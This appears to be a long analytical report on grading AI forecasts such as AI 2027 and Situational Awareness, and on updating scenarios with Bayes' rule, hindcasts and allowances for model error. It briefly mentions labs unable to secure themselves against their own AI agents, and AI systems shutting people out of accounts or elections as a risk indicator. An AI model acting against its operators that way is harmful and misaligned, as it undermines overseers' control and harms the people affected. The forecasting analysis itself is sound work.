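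The disagreement is mostly about how to extrapolate from a small delay. The delay was one month out of five, and applying a 25% delay to the rest of the story moves the most dramatic events from January to June 2027. A 60% delay would move them to 2028. Two test scores aren't enough to determine which delay is right, especially when one of the tests had little room left for improvement. Epoch AI later found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems, so to score 85%, a single model would have had to solve nearly every problem that any of them had solved.

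### A pace below 1 was likely from the start

*AI 2027* would probably have run ahead of events even if it had judged every step correctly. It mostly follows the most likely outcome at each point, and as one reader of the October post noted, a step that goes badly can add far more time than a step that goes well can save. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of taking two months, a 25% chance of taking one month and a 25% chance of taking six, a scenario that always uses the most likely length, two months, lasts 20 months. The average total is 27.5 months, which is 0.73 times the scenario's pace.

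The authors also knew that the story moved fast. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them recalled that it was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about a 20% chance that events would move faster.

A pace of 65% can therefore count against the story's timeline and still be faster than its authors forecast. A superhuman coder appears in the story 23 months after publication. The timeline model's median was December 2028, 44 months after publication, which implies an average pace of 52%. Lifland's own median of 2030 implies less than 40%. The comparison is rough, since he may have expected AI to keep up with the story for a while and then stall. But people who cite the 65% as proof that Lifland was too aggressive are measuring progress against the story rather than his forecast.

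### The August regrading

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The rise from 65% does not mean that AI progress had sped up by the same amount, because the graders had changed the list of predictions. They removed expired ones, including the test scores for mid-2025, which had been among the clearest misses. They also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly right. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current speed of progress. But judging the forecasters requires a list that nobody changes after publication, because otherwise their early mistakes would gradually disappear from the record.

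The August grading also found clear failures. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings its AI companies together into a national effort, but the graders had seen no sign of this. The story was more accurate about the gap between the two countries' best models. It has the Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and a comparison of test results put the real gap at about seven months. OpenBrain is also supposed to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The graders thought Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of that standard because they could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents, a threat the standard was not written for.

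Their largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although they thought AI had plainly become a bigger subject. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, and they may have. But forecasters can hide their errors by switching measures after seeing the results, so the original result should be reported alongside any new one.

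### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is an argument rather than a story, but it contains many claims tied to specific dates, and by mid-2026 about half of them could be judged.

| Claim | Situation in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025–26 | Leading models did very well on tests of office work and coding | Right on tests, less clear in real jobs |
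| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Roughly on that trend | On track |
| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | Ahead of his projections | Right |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of about $100 billion a year | Well below that in the spring | Late |
| Open models fade as American companies guard their methods | Chinese open models were only months behind | Wrong, on the usual reading |
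| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | AI wrote much of the code but did not yet run whole projects reliably | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | No such project | Open |
| An intelligence explosion follows before 2030 | | Too early to judge |

His forecast about open models was right if he meant that the very best models would remain closed. But he also wanted the United States to guard its companies' secrets because he thought they would give it a lasting advantage, and that advice is much weaker if anyone can download something nearly as good within months. Security might still delay a rival, though not for long, and even a short delay could be valuable in a crisis.

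The claims he has got right so far are mostly about spending and computation. The claims that made the essay famous, about automated researchers and how governments respond, have not yet been settled.

### Panels of forecasters

A single author who does well may have been lucky, so it helps to look at groups that answered the same questions in advance. The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI in 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Their outlook was therefore much closer to that of *AI 2027* than the public's is.

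| Question for the end of 2025 | Latest figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
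| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

On Cybench, many respondents guessed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract regulators. The error on revenue came partly from an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would give only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years had underestimated the next year's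 revenue.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The gaps here are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.7, which give a score of 0.258. Answering 50% to all three questions would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting skill.

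Of the three questions, respondents did worst on the one about weapons. They doubted that a model could help non-experts much, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in a separate study.

Superforecasters did badly on AI in an earlier contest too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. When the institute checked the questions that had come due by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI test results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.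 AI reached that standard in July 2025.

The survey respondents' greater accuracy does not by itself show that they were better forecasters. They were looking one year ahead instead of three, and many had already seen the results of OpenAI's o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The tournament's forecasters made their estimates before ChatGPT existed.

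The institute has since set up LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts. Many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so there is little to grade yet. A much larger survey of AI researchers can't yet be graded on human-level machines either, but its forecasts have changed sharply. Sarma and colleagues report that in a single year, its median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and its median date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. One year of news should rarely change a well-considered forecast that much, so either the researchers had been badly out of touch or many of them had never thought hard about the question.

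### Remembering the hits

People began to study *What 2026 looks like* because it seemed to have come true. Thousands of people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody has graded most of their predictions. If 200 of them had written detailed scenarios, and each scenario had a 2% chance of looking prescient by luck, about four would look prescient, and readers would remember only those.

*AI 2027* is a better test because its readers knew whose forecast it was and started checking it before the results were in, so nobody could pick it afterwards for being right. It did somewhat worse than its predecessor's reputation would suggest, as one would expect if that reputation came partly from luck, but far better than chance.

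Authors who grade themselves have a motive to be lenient. The AI Futures Project published its spreadsheets, reported its worst results prominently and scored itself harshly on research speedups, so its February grading doesn't look like an attempt to hide failures. A subtler problem is that its staff also decided which sentences of the story counted as predictions, how to group them and what their deadlines were. Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast shows how much discretion an author has in grading a loosely worded prediction. An outsider could remove most of this discretion by setting the list of predictions, the measures and the weights on the day a scenario is published.

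### Good forecasts of 2025 and claims about superintelligence

Nearly all of these forecasters predicted technology better than people's reactions to it. The evaluation of Kokotajlo's 2021 story found his technical claims generally more accurate than his social ones. The State of AI Report's predictions were likewise more accurate on technology and AI companies than on business deals and government policy. *AI 2027* had the computing power roughly right but was wrong about China's government and overestimated public attention, as did the AI 2025 survey. Revenue is a partial exception, since *AI 2027* came close but the survey's forecast was far too low.

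This pattern is bad for scenarios about superintelligence, because their endings depend heavily on how people and institutions react. Whether OpenBrain pauses, whether China signs a treaty and whether voters force a government to act are the kind of questions that forecasters have answered worst. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about what people would do once AI systems had caused serious harm.

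A correct forecast for 2025 is also weak evidence about a takeoff if skeptics would have made the same forecast. One commenter on the October check of *AI 2027* said his technical expectations diverged from the story only at the start of 2027, when the story's AI can carry on the research with little human help. Another doubted that even a hardcore skeptic would have missed the 2025 results by much more than *AI 2027* did. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected the most powerful machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Similarly, forecasters in the tournament who were more accurate on the questions that had come due were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

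The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In its February grading, it predicted that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Trends in spending and test scores can continue for years whether or not AI speeds up its own development enough to cause a takeoff. The story's figures for research speedups are more relevant to that question, but they are also the hardest to measure.

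A reader of the October check suggested a partial remedy: someone could write a much slower timeline through 2028 with the same kind of dated figures. People can now say that AI has moved at 65% or 80% of the pace of *AI 2027*, but they have no equally detailed slow story to compare it with. If a slow story written in April 2025 had predicted 78% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and $9 billion in revenue for the leading company by the end of that year, it would have been closer than *AI 2027* on the benchmark but much further off on revenue.

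## Correcting scenarios and models with new evidence

After grading a forecast, the forecaster still has to decide what to believe next. If events have moved at 65% of the pace her scenario predicted, she could push its dates back, give more weight to a slower scenario, or look for a mistake in her model. But she can do none of these if the forecast was too vague for anyone to tell whether it has failed.

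### Turning a company's claim into a test

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That description was too vague to establish which result would prove the company wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025, made the prediction testable by defining powerful AI as AI that can do three kinds of work with almost no human help: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Under this test, the prediction has failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

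The post also had to assume a probability, because Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another. It assumed the company meant about 50%, while its author's own estimate was 6%.

Rather than wait until 2027, the author worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before then. In *AI 2027*, AI takes 27 months to advance from its October 2025 level to powerful AI. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so the author compressed the story's schedule to about 60% of its length, with some adjustments.

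| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | Many months |
| December 2026 | | Nearly all research engineering |

The author expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the row for March.

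METR's measurements put AI between these two paths. The post halves METR's time horizons to allow for the messier work inside a company. The 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 become 6, not far short of the March milestone. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September becomes about 20 hours, far short of many months but already more than twice what the author expected by December.

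But the halving was a guess, and Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI suggest it was too generous. The speedup is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4× in April, above the June milestone, while METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4–2×. A clear verdict in July 2027 therefore requires agreeing beforehand on both the measure and the milestone.

A milestone can also be easy to check without meaning much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff reported speedups of only 20–40% while AI was probably writing most of their code.

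### Reweighting scenarios

The post said in advance how its author would respond to different results. If AI had kept up with Anthropic's path through June 2026, the author would have raised the 6% estimate to about 15%. If progress fell between the author's expectations and Anthropic's path, the author would expect powerful AI sooner and thought Anthropic should expect it later.

Bayes' rule gives the size of such changes. To apply it, one multiplies the probability of each scenario by the probability of the new evidence in that scenario, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Suppose officials have three scenarios for when AI will automate AI research. In 2027, a company shows that its AI can usually finish month-long engineering projects without help. The officials had already estimated how likely this result would be in each scenario.

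| AI research automated | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 53% |
| In the 2030s | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 44% |
| Later or never | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3% |

The result was twice as likely under the first scenario as under the second. Because the first scenario was less probable before the result, it is now only slightly more probable than the second. The officials should keep planning for both.

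They need to write down the third column before the result arrives, because afterwards a supporter of the slowest scenario can always say it allowed for good engineering tools all along. They must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a newspaper covers the company's demonstration a month later and they apply the same figures again, their probability for the first scenario rises to 70% even though they have learned nothing new.

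The products add up to 0.34, which is the probability of the result across all the officials' scenarios. A very low total warns that the truth may be a scenario nobody wrote, even though Bayes' rule will still produce new probabilities that sum to 100%. The AI Futures Project was in this position in November 2026, when even its most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic. Officials can prepare by reserving perhaps 10% for "none of these", though they will have to guess how likely any piece of evidence is in a future they haven't imagined.

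An analyst can also use the rule in reverse to work out how strong someone thinks a piece of evidence is. Going from 6% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so the author must have thought the June milestones were about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as if it wasn't. Someone who started at Anthropic's 50% and agreed about the strength of the evidence would have gone to 73%.

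### Choosing what to watch

Evidence changes the weights on scenarios only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. A useful indicator must also have a reasonable chance both of occurring and of not occurring. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for indicators of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, named earlier events that would change that estimate, and gave a new estimate assuming each event happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows a probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers then rewrote the events as 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about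 a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list.

The researchers scored a question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. Suppose she puts the risk at 10%. A question about an event that has a 50% chance of happening, and would move her to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, would score about 4.5%. A question about an event that would move her to 90%, but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, would score about 0.5%.

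The best question from the interviews, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. None of the popular questions the researchers took from forecasting websites scored above 0.3%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

These scores come from very few people, so one person's strong opinion could move a question to the top. The one-minute filter was also unreliable. The researchers kept one question picked at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI making purchases by itself, and the experts later ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

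Whether a warning sign raises or lowers experts' estimates of extinction risk can depend on how the question describes it. One question asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. The experts thought extinction was about twice as likely if this happened. A reader of a summary asked why such a warning wouldn't reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that a similar group in another study said they would lower their estimates after warnings in which AI killed large numbers of people. An event can therefore indicate danger without causing it, so a government that prevents the event doesn't necessarily make the world safer.

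Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the outcome with and without each of the four best indicators. This gives the researchers more answers than eight superforecasters could, but nobody can check most of them against the outcome before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking earlier, as questions come due in 2030, whether forecasters change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

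### Hindcasting and sensitivity analysis

Analysts often use a model to estimate how likely some evidence is in each scenario, and the model needs testing too. In a hindcast, an analyst gives the model only the data available at some past date, runs it forward to a later date that has also passed, and compares the output with what happened.

For example, an analyst could start from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and check which of the three doubling times drawn from METR's data leads to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours by September. The middle one comes closest, but the slowest also gives 40 hours if the true starting horizon was 20 hours, and the fastest does if it was 8. Both starting points are well within METR's wide interval, so this hindcast can't rule out any of the three trends, and she would have to repeat it from other dates.

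titotal's backward run of a curve from the *AI 2027* timeline model was a similar test. Such tests can find a bad model, but passing them is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because a modeler who knows what happened can adjust the model until it fits. They also can't test the part of a model that describes an intelligence explosion, since there hasn't been one.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't require past data, but analysts usually change one input at a time, which can hide how the inputs interact. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 40 hours and needs one of 1,000 hours to automate coding. If the horizon doubles every 3 months, that takes 14 months. Raising the requirement to 10,000 hours adds 10 months, and slowing the doubling to 6 months adds 14. These delays sum to 24 months, but making both changes together adds 34, because the slower doubling also applies to the growth from 1,000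 to 10,000 hours. Analysts should therefore vary uncertain inputs together as well as separately.

### Allowing for the model to be wrong

A model can pass every test and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Its output is really the probability of an event given that the argument behind the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility:

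P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 1% risk of catastrophe. An official is 90% sure that the model is sound, and thinks the risk would be 30% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.9%. More than three-quarters of that comes from the chance that the model is unsound.

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in tiny probabilities, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In their example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability becomes just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. The same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10%. But the chance that a model of AI is flawed is much larger than one in a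 thousand, so it matters for ordinary probabilities too. It also lowers very high estimates. If the estimate from the official's model had been 95% instead of 1%, the same adjustment would reduce it to 88.5%.

Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. For a forecast of an intelligence explosion, the theory might be that improvements get harder to find at a steady rate. The model might represent all research input as one quantity, and the calculations are the code. If an analyst gives these a 96%, 95% and 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. The 99% may be too high, since about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

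The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the model is wrong. If the official had said 10% instead of 30%, his overall estimate would be 1.9%, and if he had said 50%, it would be 5.9%. If he refused to guess and used the model's 1%, he would be acting as if the model couldn't be wrong.

A second model can help more than further thought about that number. Suppose another model also gives 1%, is equally trustworthy, and fails for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are wrong is 1%, so the overall risk falls to about 1.3%. But if the second model fails in half the cases where the first one does, perhaps because both teams made the same assumption about chips, the risk is about 2.5%.

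### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Models of AI rarely get this kind of independent check. RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues finds that most of the influential models each come from a single person or team. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them, look for coding errors or build alternatives. Critics such as titotal have done some of this on their own initiative. Lifland told AXRP that another reader, Peter Johnson, had already pointed out problems with the *AI 2027* timeline model, but without publishing a long critique. Public trust in a forecast shouldn't depend on whether volunteers have time to check it.

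Sarma and colleagues recommend paying people to find faults in models. One team would rebuild a model from its description, which would catch errors in calculation. Others would build rival models with a different structure, which could reveal a bad theory. A "red team" would look for plausible conditions under which the forecast fails. They also recommend a public comparison of the assumptions behind the leading models, so that readers can see when two models agree only because they share an input. The people who do this work should be independent of the companies whose futures they are predicting.

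The review also recommends deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider its plans. If AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. The evidence needed before acting should depend on the policy. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security rules should be based on what AI can do in tests. Governments can wait for actual job losses before helping workers, but they have to set up the programs years earlier.

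Sarma and colleagues don't want such triggers to set off a policy automatically. They observe that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, without any sudden change in policy, and that people disagree about what a threshold means even when AI crosses it. This is a fair objection to automatic rules, but a government that commits to nothing can explain away every result. It could instead commit to a review within 30 days and a published answer, and officials could still decide that a result was less important than it looked.

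Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review. They gave outlines to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then revised the drafts and checked every citation. They found references to papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations and claims that overstated their sources. Careful checking catches errors like these, but missing arguments are harder to notice, particularly if all three models tend to omit the same ones. The review also relied on products of three companies whose futures it discusses, although it recommends that forecasters be independent of such companies. Its recommendations are standard practice in other fields, and their merit doesn't depend on who wrote the sentences. Readers have more reason to worry about which critics of AGI forecasting the review left out.

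### Tests that stop separating scenarios

Even a good plan for updating fails if the measurements come out the same in every scenario. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. In 2020, the chance of a score above 85% by 2023 might have been 60% under a fast scenario and 10% under a slow one, so GPT-4's result would have been strong evidence for the fast scenario. Once nearly every model scores that high, the next result is equally likely under both scenarios and gives no reason to favor either. METR had the same problem in the spring of 2026, when it had trouble measuring horizons above 16 hours.

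An AI model can also score well because it saw the test during training. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test. Officials have to allow for this when they reweight scenarios. Suppose the month-long projects in the earlier example came from a public test, and leaked answers would give AI a 25% chance of passing even in the slowest scenario. If the other figures stayed the same, the update would leave that scenario with a probability of 13% instead of 3%.

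Who pays for a test also matters. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues therefore want lasting public or charitable funding for evaluators outside the companies. These evaluators could add new questions every month, generate tasks at the moment of testing, and keep some tests secret. New tests make it harder to follow a trend, so evaluators should test the same models on both the old and new versions for a while before the old one becomes too easy.

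### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect what they predict, because they reach the people who build and regulate AI. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described it as an observation. The semiconductor industry then built its planning documents around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law's long success is therefore partly evidence of good coordination, and a trend that nobody is trying to meet might not last as long.

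A forecast of fast AI progress could help cause that progress in the same way, by attracting money and talent or by persuading each company that its rivals are about to win. It could also prevent what it predicts, if a government takes the warning seriously. *AI 2027* might have done either. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was far larger than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his predictions. He thinks many readers realized that powerful AI could arrive quickly, and that some people went into AI safety because of the story. But he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios it inspired. These are an author's impressions of his own work, and they don't show that any company or government acted differently.

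Such effects make forecasts harder to grade. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI disaster has a 40% chance without new safety rules and a 10% chance with them. If the rules have a 20% chance of passing, the overall risk is 34%. Her report then alarms legislators and raises the chance of new rules to 60%, which lowers the risk to 22%. Her figure of 34% is now wrong, although she made no mistake. If the rules pass and no disaster follows, critics may say she exaggerated the risk and she may say her report prevented one, but no one can tell from the 34% figure alone who is right.

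She can avoid part of this problem by publishing the 40% and the 10% separately, following RAND's recommendation to make forecasts conditional on what governments do. Both figures remain valid whether or not anyone listens to her, and they are more useful to a legislator because they show how much she expects the rules to help. Only one can be tested, because the rules will either pass or not. But if she makes similar pairs of forecasts for many smaller decisions, such as whether a company delays a product or a state requires an audit, others can check how well calibrated she is on the forecasts whose conditions are met.
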